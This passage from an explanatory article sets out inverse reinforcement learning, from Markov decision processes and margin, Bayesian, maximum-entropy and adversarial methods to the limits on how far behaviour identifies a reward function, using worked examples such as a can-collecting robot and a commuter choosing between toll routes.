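# Inverse reinforcement learning and interpretable descriptions of an agent's strategy

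## What is the difference between an agent's reward function and its strategy?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use a record of an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent was trying to achieve. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. IRL produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, on the assumption that the agent seeks a high total. An interpretable strategy description is based on the same record but states how the agent chooses, using rules, a flowchart, a short program or a few sentences. Researchers present both as explanations of behaviour, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, someone who learns that a chess player wants to win has learnt her reward function, but not how many moves ahead she looks.

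### The Markov decision process

According to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), most IRL methods model the observed agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of an agent that makes a series of choices in a world that responds to them. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), gives the example of a robot that runs on a rechargeable battery and collects empty soda cans in an office.

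A *state* is the situation at one moment. For the robot, it is the battery level, high or low. A state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement is called the Markov property, and it gives the process its name. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when its battery is low, go back to its base and recharge. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. It is usually probabilistic, since a search may or may not run the battery down. The *reward* is the number that follows an action. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 for a flat battery, after which somebody has to rescue it.

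Sutton and Barto leave the remaining quantities as symbols. If we replace these symbols with round numbers, the whole process fits in a small table. The rewards for searching and waiting are the average number of cans collected during each.

| Battery | Action | What happens | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Battery stays high | 0.5 | 2 |
| High | Search | Battery falls to low | 0.5 | 2 |
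| High | Wait | Battery stays high | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Battery stays low | 0.5 | 2 |
| Low | Search | Battery runs out; rescue and recharge | 0.5 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Battery stays low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | Battery returns to high | 1 | 0 |

The agent wants a high total over time, and that total is the *return*. Because the robot may go on working indefinitely, the sum could be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

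G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. The robot has two options when its battery is high and three when it is low, so it has six possible policies if it always does the same thing in the same state. The MDP defines the agent's problem and consists of the states, actions, transitions, reward function and discount factor. A policy is a proposed solution to that problem, not part of it.

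### From reward to policy, and back

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes the step from reward to policy. The aim is an optimal policy, one whose expected return no other policy beats from any state. For the can-collecting robot, pencil and paper will do. Take the policy "search on high, recharge on low" and write V for the expected return from each state:

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low)]

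V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

The solution is about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. The policy is optimal because no single departure from it does better. On a low battery, waiting once and then returning to the policy is worth 12.2, and searching once is worth 11.3. On a high battery, waiting once is worth 13.4. This result depends on the discount factor. A robot with the same rewards but γ = 0 would wait on a low battery, because waiting yields one can immediately and recharging yields none.

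RL proper is for harder cases, in which the agent does not know the transitions and rewards beforehand and has to find a good policy by trial and error. Chess programs have learnt this way from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts how such programs, by playing against themselves, came to exceed the best human and computer players. The reward contained no advice about how to play. Sutton and Barto think it should contain none, since a reward conveys "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". If a designer also rewarded the program for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game.

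For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even a robot putting a peg in a hole needs a reward function that is far from trivial if it sees only camera pixels. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might reward it for matching the speed of the traffic, find that it cuts in too close to the car behind, and then spend some time adjusting the reward. Recordings of human drivers merging safely are much easier to get.

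IRL uses such recordings to infer reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for MDPs as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for helping a machine learn a skill from an expert, and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. In Arora and Doshi's formal version, the input is an MDP without its reward function, plus a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions taken in them. The output is the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Given a log in which the can-collecting robot searches on high and recharges on low, an IRL method finds rewards that would make this a good policy. To do so, it must assume a *planner*, a procedure that turns a reward function and beliefs about the world into a policy.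 Ng and Russell assume a planner that optimises perfectly. The recovered rewards may differ from the original ones, since a rescue penalty of 30 would lead to the same log as a penalty of 3.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations based on the estimated reward function improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

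Imitation learning aims to find a policy that reproduces the demonstrations. Its most direct form, behavioural cloning, skips the reward and fits a rule from states to actions, much as a program learns to label photographs. For the robot, the rule would be to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Rawat and Rust stress that this requires no assumption that the agent is acting optimally, or even sensibly. Authors differ on whether IRL is an alternative to imitation learning or a branch of it; *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) treats it as a branch. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also classes both IRL and behavioural cloning as imitation learning, and distinguishes two measures of success. The first compares the learned policy's behaviour with the expert's, and the second, which applies only to IRL, compares the recovered reward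 with the true one.

Copying a policy is simpler than inferring the reward function, but the reward function can still be used to find the best action when the environment changes. Suppose the robot's charger develops a fault and works only half the time. The rewards have not changed, but the best action on a low battery is now to wait, which is worth 10, while going to the charger and then waiting is worth 9.8. Anyone who knows the reward function and the fault can work this out, but the cloned policy keeps sending the robot to the charger.

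Economists have long estimated preferences for the same reason. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for decades, with little variation in the rate, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how owners with those preferences would behave under other rates. Their model implied that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The reliability of such a forecast depends on whether the estimated preferences are right, which a good fit to past purchases does not guarantee.

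### Three questions about an agent

Neither the reward function nor the policy specifies how the robot gets from a battery reading to an action. Three robots could all search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, but choose those actions in different ways. One might solve the equations above again at every step, another might look up the answer in a stored two-line rule, and a third might simulate a few possible afternoons and stop as soon as one option is clearly ahead. An observer who sees only their movements around the office could not tell them apart, although they compute different things and take different amounts of time. They would also respond differently to the fault in the charger. The robot with the stored rule would carry on as before, while the robot that solves the equations would start to wait, provided somebody had updated its transition probabilities.

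There are therefore three things to ask about an agent. What does it value? What does it do in each situation? How does it arrive at the choice? The reward function answers the question about values, and the policy answers the question about behaviour. The *strategy* is the procedure by which the agent chooses, including what it inspects and when it stops deliberating. (Game theorists use "strategy" for what is here a policy, which causes some confusion between the fields.)

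A strategy can be treated with the same mathematics as outward behaviour. Sutton and Barto note that an action in an MDP may be purely mental, such as choosing what to think about. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) build on this idea in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, using a metalevel MDP. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are computations, including the decision to stop thinking and act. Each computation gives a negative reward, and stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of the best plan found so far. A policy for this process specifies which computation to perform given the agent's current beliefs, so it is a strategy in the sense above, defined precisely enough to optimise.

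In one example, an investor has to pick one product from a table that lists returns, management charges and lock-in periods. Her reward function describes what she values. It is a weighted sum, say 0.4 times the returns, minus 0.2 times the charges, minus 0.3 times the lock-in, plus a little if the product is linked to the market. Her strategy is how she uses the table to choose. She looks at returns first because they carry the most weight, drops the products that do badly, checks a few more details of the rest, and stops when further reading is unlikely to change her mind. Another investor with the same weights might read row by row and stop after the third product. The two could buy different products because their strategies differ, even though their reward functions are identical.

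What an agent values and how it arrives at a choice belong to different levels of analysis in the scheme David Marr set out in his 1982 book *Vision*. Values belong to the *computational* level, which covers what a system computes and why. The process of choosing belongs to the *algorithmic* level, which covers the representations and steps the system uses. Below both is the physical machinery. The course page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* repeats his example of a cash register, in which the theory of addition is at the computational level and the procedure of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying is at the algorithmic level. Knowing one level narrows the possibilities at the other but doesn't determine it, since many procedures add correctly. In an earlier version of the scheme, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) held that the problem determines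 the computation, whereas the choice of algorithm also depends on the available mechanisms. An account of how the investor chooses therefore has to include facts about her time and memory that her weights don't contain. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) emphasise that Marr's levels are levels of analysis and don't correspond to larger and smaller parts of a system, so a reward function can describe an agent correctly even if no component inside the agent stores it.

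### What makes a description interpretable

A description of an agent is interpretable here if a person can use it to predict what the agent will do or to carry out the strategy themselves. Carrying out the strategy is usually the harder test. For example, knowing that a driver avoids hills is enough to predict many of the driver's turns, but not enough to navigate by. Skirzyński and colleagues explicitly use the harder test, giving people a flowchart of a strategy and measuring whether their decisions improve.

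The form of a description does not determine whether a person can understand it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can work through it unaided. A small decision tree is simulatable but a very deep one is not, and a neural network with only a few hidden nodes may be. Reward functions vary in the same way. "One point per can, minus three per rescue" is readable, whereas the reward function in the Google Maps study has 360 million parameters.

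Glanois and colleagues use "interpretable" more narrowly, for models that are transparent in themselves, and use "explainability" when a separate method produces an account of an opaque model after training. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed vocabulary and that many writers treat the two words as synonyms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) draws a similar line between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations, but uses "explanation" for both. On the narrow definition, the flowcharts of Skirzyński and colleagues would count as explanations of a policy rather than interpretable policies, because their algorithm derives them from a policy that a machine has already learnt. A person can follow such a flowchart equally well in either case, but the distinction matters because an account constructed after training can misdescribe the agent, whereas readable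 rules that the agent itself runs on cannot. One therefore has to check the account's *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces the agent's actual choices.

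## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward function?

Rawat and Rust describe the usual IRL procedure as two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts a candidate reward function, and the inner loop solves the MDP for that candidate to produce behaviour that can be compared with the demonstrations. The reward function may be a table with one number per state, a set of weights on a few measured features, or a neural network. Many candidates usually fit the demonstrations equally well, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. The methods below differ mainly in that rule and in how rational they assume the agent is.

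### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell assumed a perfectly rational agent. In the simplest of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the agent's whole policy and all the transition probabilities, and the algorithm returns a table R with one reward for each state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and P_a the matrix when it takes some other action a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), a magazine introduction to IRL, gives their central result. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

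(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the expected return V from each state under the policy, written as the solution to the same kind of simultaneous equations as the can-collecting robot's. Multiplying V by P gives the average value of the next state if the agent does what its policy prescribes, and multiplying it by P_a gives the average if it does a instead. The inequality therefore requires that, from every state, the agent's own action leads to a next state at least as good on average as any alternative. As the derivation in Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows, the reward for the present state drops out, because the agent receives it whatever it does.

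A reward for battery level alone can't explain the can-collecting robot's behavior, since the only reward tables that satisfy the inequality give both levels the same reward. The same comparison works if rewards depend on actions. Suppose an observer knows every reward except the penalty p for a rescue, and has a log in which the robot searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one. On a low battery, recharging is worth 12.4 and a single search is worth 12.8 − 0.5p. Recharging is at least as good whenever p is about 0.76 or more, and the observer can learn nothing else about the penalty from the log.

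A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to pick an informative solution, and they used a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. The programme chooses R to maximise

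Σ over states of [Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, next-best action)] − λ × Σ|R(s)|

subject to the inequality and to an upper limit on the size of any reward. The first sum favours rewards under which the agent's choices are clearly better than the alternatives. The λ term favours tables with few non-zero entries, and the user sets its strength.

For the robot's rescue penalty, a small λ gives 1.24 and a large λ gives 0.76. The true penalty was 3. A penalty above 1.24 would not widen the gap further, because waiting, with a value of 12.2, would then be the next-best action on a low battery. The programme returns a definite answer, but it comes partly from Ng and Russell's preferences for wide gaps and small rewards, which The Gradient calls heuristics.

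A table of rewards is impractical when there are very many states. Ng and Russell's other two algorithms replace it with a weighted sum of features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + …, where a feature φ might be a car's average speed. One of these algorithms works from recorded trajectories, so it doesn't need the expert's whole policy. It compares the expert's estimated return with that of a randomly generated policy and chooses weights that favour the expert. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the comparison, and repeats.

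### Matching what the expert accumulates

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this loop but set a more modest aim. They wanted a policy that does about as well as the expert by the expert's own reward function, even if nobody ever finds out what that function is. They assumed that the expert is trying, not necessarily with success, to maximise w·φ(s), a weighted sum of known features. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average:

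μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected return of a policy π is w·μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return for any weights, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations doesn't need the true w to match the expert's return.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
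2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use RL to find the best policy for these weights, compute its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm outputs a collection of policies. A designer can inspect them and pick one, or a program can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average close to the expert's. The weights are a by-product, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function.

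The weights can be arbitrary. For example, a commuter can get to work by route A, which takes 20 minutes and has a toll of 2, or route B, which takes 30 minutes and has no toll. Over 100 days she takes A on 80 and B on 20, so her average journey takes 22 minutes and costs 1.6 in tolls. If the algorithm starts from the policy "always B", her average journey is 8 minutes shorter than under that policy and costs 1.6 more in tolls, so step 2 gives a negative weight to minutes and a positive weight to tolls. The best policy for those weights is "always A", and a mixture of 80% "always A" and 20% "always B" matches her exactly. If the algorithm starts from "always A", the signs are reversed, as if she liked long journeys and disliked tolls. It then finds "always B" and ends with the same mixture.

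Abbeel and Ng could guarantee their algorithm's performance. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. They tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, whereas methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more or never came close.

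They also recorded one of themselves driving a simulated car in five styles, for two minutes each, and the learned policies imitated every style. The weights mostly made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver and +0.234 for one who hit as many cars as possible. For a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, the weight was 0.81 on the middle lane and only 0.009 on collisions, although the car hit everything in its path.

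### Agents that make noisy choices

A perfectly rational commuter would use both routes only if they were equally good, and a tie does not explain why she takes A four times as often as B. Methods that look for a wide margin have the same difficulty with any inconsistent or imperfect demonstrator, because no reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than everything else. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead treats the demonstrations as evidence about the reward function. Its method gives each possible reward function a prior probability, then uses the demonstrations to update it to a posterior probability.

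To do this, it needs the probability that an agent with a given reward function would take each action. Rawat and Rust describe the assumed planner as a softmax rule:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and behaving optimally from then on. Better actions are more likely, but worse ones still have some chance. With σ close to 0 the agent nearly always takes the best action, and with a very large σ it chooses almost at random. The probability of the whole record is the product of these terms over all the observed choices, and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

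P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

It is impossible to list every reward function and compute its probability, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method takes a random walk through the possible reward functions and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It produces a large set of plausible reward functions, which can be used to compute an average or a range.

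In the commuter example, setting σ = 1 puts rewards in units of the noise. With a flat prior, the reward for A probably exceeds the reward for B by between 0.9 and 1.9. A hundred days of data cannot narrow the range much further. The observer can also encode common sense in the prior. If the prior rules out a liking for tolls, so does the posterior. Rawat and Rust note that a prior was implicit in the older work too. Ng and Russell's margin method is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under a prior under which most rewards are likely to be zero.

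Applying the softmax rule to one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. At the first junction, the driver has two options of equal value and takes each half the time. The separate route therefore gets a probability of 50 per cent, and the two that share a road get 25 per cent each. The same routes can have different probabilities on the return journey.

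### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues avoided this by giving probabilities to whole paths. They kept Abbeel and Ng's condition that the average feature counts have to match the demonstrations. Many distributions over paths meet that condition, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as the condition allows. Any other choice would build in preferences that the data do not support. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution is

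P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ))/Z, where R(ζ) = θ·f(ζ)

In this formula ζ is a path, f(ζ) lists the total of each feature along it, θ contains the reward weights, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The planner therefore usually takes paths with high reward and rarely takes those with very low reward.

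The weights that give the demonstrations the highest probability under this formula are also the ones that make the feature counts match. To find them, the algorithm starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them along the gradient of the log-likelihood L, the logarithm of that probability:

∇L(θ) = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the demonstrators drive more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The expected counts depend on every possible path, and a road network has too many to list, so the algorithm computes the counts in two passes. A backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the combined weight of all paths from there to the destination. The ratios between these totals give the probability of each turn. A forward pass then starts at the origin and uses the turn probabilities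 to compute the expected number of times the driver uses each segment.

With two paths, the commuter's case can be done by hand. Write θ₁ for the weight on a minute and θ₂ for the weight on a unit of toll. The model has to make A four times as likely as B, so

R(A) − R(B) = −10θ₁ + 2θ₂ = ln 4 = 1.39

That is one equation with two unknowns, and the data provide no second equation. Maximum entropy IRL fixes the difference between the two rewards but not the weights. The gradient is (0.8 − P(A)) × (−10, 2), where P(A) is the model's current probability for route A. Starting from zero weights, P(A) is 0.5 and the gradient is (−3, 0.6). Later steps point in the same direction and shrink as P(A) approaches 0.8. The weights end at about −0.133 per minute and +0.027 per unit of toll, so this reward function implies that the commuter likes paying tolls.

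Weights of −0.339 and −1 fit exactly as well, and they describe a much more ordinary person, who would pay a toll of about 1 to save three minutes. Gradient ascent never reaches them from zero, because they aren't on the line it moves along. The result also depends on the units. If the observer records tolls in hundredths of a unit and runs the same procedure, the toll accounts for almost all of the reward difference. The table shows the three sets of weights and the share of days each predicts for route A if the toll doubled to 4.

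| How the weights arise | Per minute | Per unit of toll | Route A at a toll of 2 | Route A at a toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from zero | −0.133 | +0.027 | 80% | 81% |
| Same, toll in hundredths | −0.0003 | +0.69 | 80% | 94% |
| A solution with a dislike of tolls | −0.339 | −1 | 80% | 35% |

Time and toll always change together in this record, so it provides only one equation. Data from a few days with a different toll, or from a third route, would provide a second.

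Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to much richer data: GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always picked the fastest route and 75.3 per cent for a margin method. Rawat and Rust report the 78.8 per cent figure as nearly 80 per cent of paths, but only 53 per cent of the trips matched the prediction over at least nine-tenths of their distance. The improvement over the fastest-route model is useful but not large, so travel time alone accounts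 for most of what these drivers did.

The path formula works better for roads, which are predictable, than for actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 2 and another gives 0 or 4 with equal chance. The approximation in the 2008 paper multiplies each path's exp(R) by the probability of its outcomes. This gives the path with a reward of 4 so much weight that the model takes the gamble 79 per cent of the time. The person being modelled might not like risk, and the fitted reward would then have to correct for a preference that the formula introduced. Ziebart and colleagues removed this bias in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy* IRL, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, not the randomness in the world. It gives the two actions in the example equal probability.

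### The same model in economics

Economists had arrived at almost the same model two decades earlier. In 1987, Rust extended McFadden's theory of one-off choices, such as how to travel to work, to sequences of choices. Economists now call this approach dynamic discrete choice. The agent in this theory is perfectly rational, but her choices look random to the observer because she knows things the observer doesn't. For example, a commuter may take a different route on days when she has a parcel to collect.

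Dynamic discrete choice represents these hidden considerations by adding a random number to the reward of each action. If the random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, and are independent from one day to the next, the choice probabilities take a familiar form. With the noise scale set to 1,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the actions

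P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are also the equations of maximum causal entropy IRL. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the usual maximum over actions because the agent can expect to benefit from hidden considerations that arise later. In Bayesian IRL, Q contains an ordinary maximum, so the agent plans as if its future choices will be free of noise, even though its current choices are noisy. Rawat and Rust regard that as inconsistent.

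An economist who fitted this model to the commuter would get the same 1.39, but would explain the 20 days on route B as good decisions made for unrecorded reasons. Under the IRL reading, the commuter took route B on those days because the decision rule is partly random. Rawat and Rust find this hard to justify as a theory of people, because it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. Choice data cannot distinguish the two accounts, since both predict the same frequencies. The difference still affects what the reward function means, because on the economists' account it leaves out part of the agent's reward.

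The two fields also developed similar algorithms. Rust's nested fixed point method solves the equations above again for each candidate set of weights, as maximum entropy IRL does, and the computation needed for an exact solution rises roughly with the cube of the number of states. Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided these repeated solutions by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to work out the future consequences of each action. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this calculation has to run only once, before the search for weights begins. Their method is less precise because noise in the estimated probabilities carries over into the weights.

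### Neural networks and adversarial training

All the weighted-sum methods depend on somebody choosing the right features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) replaced the sum with a neural network that can combine its inputs non-linearly. The training signal is still the difference between observed and expected values, but now the values are visits to each state. If the demonstrators visit a state more often than the model predicts, training adjusts the network to raise that state's reward. The resulting network parameters assign a reward to any state, but they are not weights on features that a person has named.

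This still requires solving the MDP after every change to the reward, and therefore knowing the transition probabilities. In 2016 Finn, Levine and Abbeel reduced the computation with guided cost learning, which runs only a few steps of RL between changes and estimates the expected behaviour from sampled trajectories. Adversarial methods also use samples. They train a policy together with a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates whether behaviour came from the expert or from the policy. The discriminator's output serves as a reward for the policy, which becomes more like the expert until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them. Ho and Ermon used this method in 2016 in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It produces a good imitator but no reusable reward, because the discriminator's scores depend on the transition probabilities during training.

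Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) changed the discriminator so that a reward could be taken out of it. Their method is adversarial IRL, or AIRL. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the discriminator's estimate that the move came from the expert is

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s))

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where π is the current policy, and g and h are neural networks. Training alternates between two steps. The discriminator learns to separate the expert's moves from the policy's, and RL then improves the policy using the discriminator's scores as rewards. When the two sets of moves become indistinguishable, D is one half everywhere, and f must then equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For the commuter, f would be ln 0.8 for route A and ln 0.2 for route B, and the difference is again 1.39.

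Splitting f into g and h separates what the agent values from what follows from how the environment works. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the logarithm of an action's probability is Q(s, a) − V(s). If each action has only one possible outcome, this equals r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f, so g can represent the reward and h can represent V. The shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), doesn't affect which policy is best, because its discounted sum over a whole trajectory cancels to −h at the starting state. But it does depend on the transitions, because V does, so a reward that still contained it could mislead an agent in a changed environment. The user therefore discards h after training and keeps g.

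Fu and colleagues demonstrated the benefit with a simulated four-legged robot. After they disabled two of its legs, the policy trained with GAIL failed completely, but the robot could learn a new crawling gait using the reward from AIRL. Their proof that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, requires that every action have a deterministic outcome, that the true reward depend only on the state, and that g take only the state as input. Otherwise, the split between g and h is approximate, and parts of the reward can shift from one to the other.

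Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) dealt with such a case in a study of people reading serial fiction, where the reward depends on the action because reading the next chapter takes money or time and stopping does not. Borrowing a method from economics, they fixed the reward for one action in advance, assuming that a reader who abandons the story gets zero from then on. With that value fixed, the training data determine the reward for reading on, which their neural network computes from the text of the chapters. They then used the network to compare pricing schemes and found that it pays to charge for the most engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free. The estimated reward for reading on depends on the assumption about stopping, and zero is the wrong value if readers who stop turn to another book they enjoy.

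### Where the methods stand

Current research concentrates on estimating rewards reliably from recorded data when the transition probabilities are unknown. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combined Hotz and Miller's shortcut with temporal-difference learning, an RL technique that estimates long-run values from observed transitions without a model of the world. Kang and colleagues (2025) developed GLADIUS, which uses one neural network for Q and another for the expected value of the next state, then subtracts to get the reward. They proved that the method's error shrinks steadily with more data and training, provided that the networks can represent the true functions and that the reward of one action in each state is known beforehand.

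These techniques make IRL practical in large problems, but they still make a strong assumption about the agent. Rawat and Rust point out that a method that learns from observed transitions assumes the agent's beliefs match those transitions. A driver who wrongly thinks the motorway is always jammed will appear to dislike motorways. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who plan imperfectly, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from bad planning or mistaken beliefs.

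An agent's beliefs are easier to infer when its reward is known. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves, assuming that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This let them estimate what the players believed about their chances with each serve. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because those beliefs were distorted. An IRL method that assumed the players' beliefs were correct would have had to explain the same serves by a reward for something other than winning.

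## How far does behaviour determine the reward?

Behaviour usually narrows the reward function to a set of candidates rather than a single one. Economists and computer scientists call this *partial identifiability*. The commuter's choices between two routes fitted many different prices for a minute of her time, and observing her on the same routes for more days would not have narrowed the range. If two reward functions lead an agent to do the same thing in every state, we cannot tell them apart from its behaviour, however long we observe it.

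### Different rewards, same behaviour

The all-zero reward fits any perfectly rational agent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another trivial candidate, which rewards the agent for whatever the observer saw it do and for nothing else. A less drastic change is to rescale the reward. If we double every reward, a rational agent still ranks its options in the same order, so it behaves as before.

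*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, can change a reward function almost beyond recognition. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. These terms cancel over a whole trajectory, as the shaping terms in adversarial IRL do, so R′ and R have the same optimal policies. If the process can end, Φ must be zero in the final state.

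For example, an agent might move through a corridor with states 1, 2 and 3 and then an exit. It can step forward, step back or stand still, and it receives a reward only for reaching the exit. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials of the three states and the exit are 0, 5, 2 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | −3.2 |
| 3 to exit | 1 | −1 |
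| 3 back to 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | −5 |

Walking straight out from state 1 has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 under the original reward and 4.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 − 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 under the shaped reward. Walking out is still the best policy under the shaped reward, even though in state 3 the immediate reward is 2.5 for turning back and −1 for leaving. An agent that turns back receives −3.2 when it returns to state 3, so turning back before leaving has a total return of −1.19, compared with −1 for leaving at once and −2 for never leaving.

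Someone who read the shaped table as an explanation would think the agent likes state 2 and dislikes the exit, although it heads for the exit as fast as it can. A single entry in a learned reward table can therefore be very misleading. Having several equivalent tables is sometimes useful, though, because a user can pick the most readable one.

Adding the same number to every reward has no effect on behaviour in a process that never ends, but it can change what the agent does in the corridor, which has an exit. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step makes standing still for ever worth 2 and leaving from state 3 worth only 1.2, so the agent stays.

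### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows, for each kind of data, which changes to the reward function cannot be detected. It assumes unlimited data from an agent, or a human judge, that behaves exactly as the learning method supposes.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
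|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in this environment |
| A policy with softmax noise of known size | Potential shaping; redistribution between outcomes of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the above, plus rescaling |
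| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

An optimal policy reveals little about the reward because it shows which action is best but not by how much. A noisy agent reveals more, since it often chooses slightly worse actions but rarely chooses much worse ones. A reward of zero everywhere then fits only an agent that chooses at random, and doubling the rewards would make the agent's choices visibly more consistent.

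The same reasoning explains why, in the table, noisy judgements are more informative than perfectly consistent ones when a person watches two recordings and picks the better one. If the noise scale is 1 and the person prefers one recording 73 per cent of the time, we can infer that they value it one unit more than the other, but if they always prefer it, we can infer only that they value it more. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

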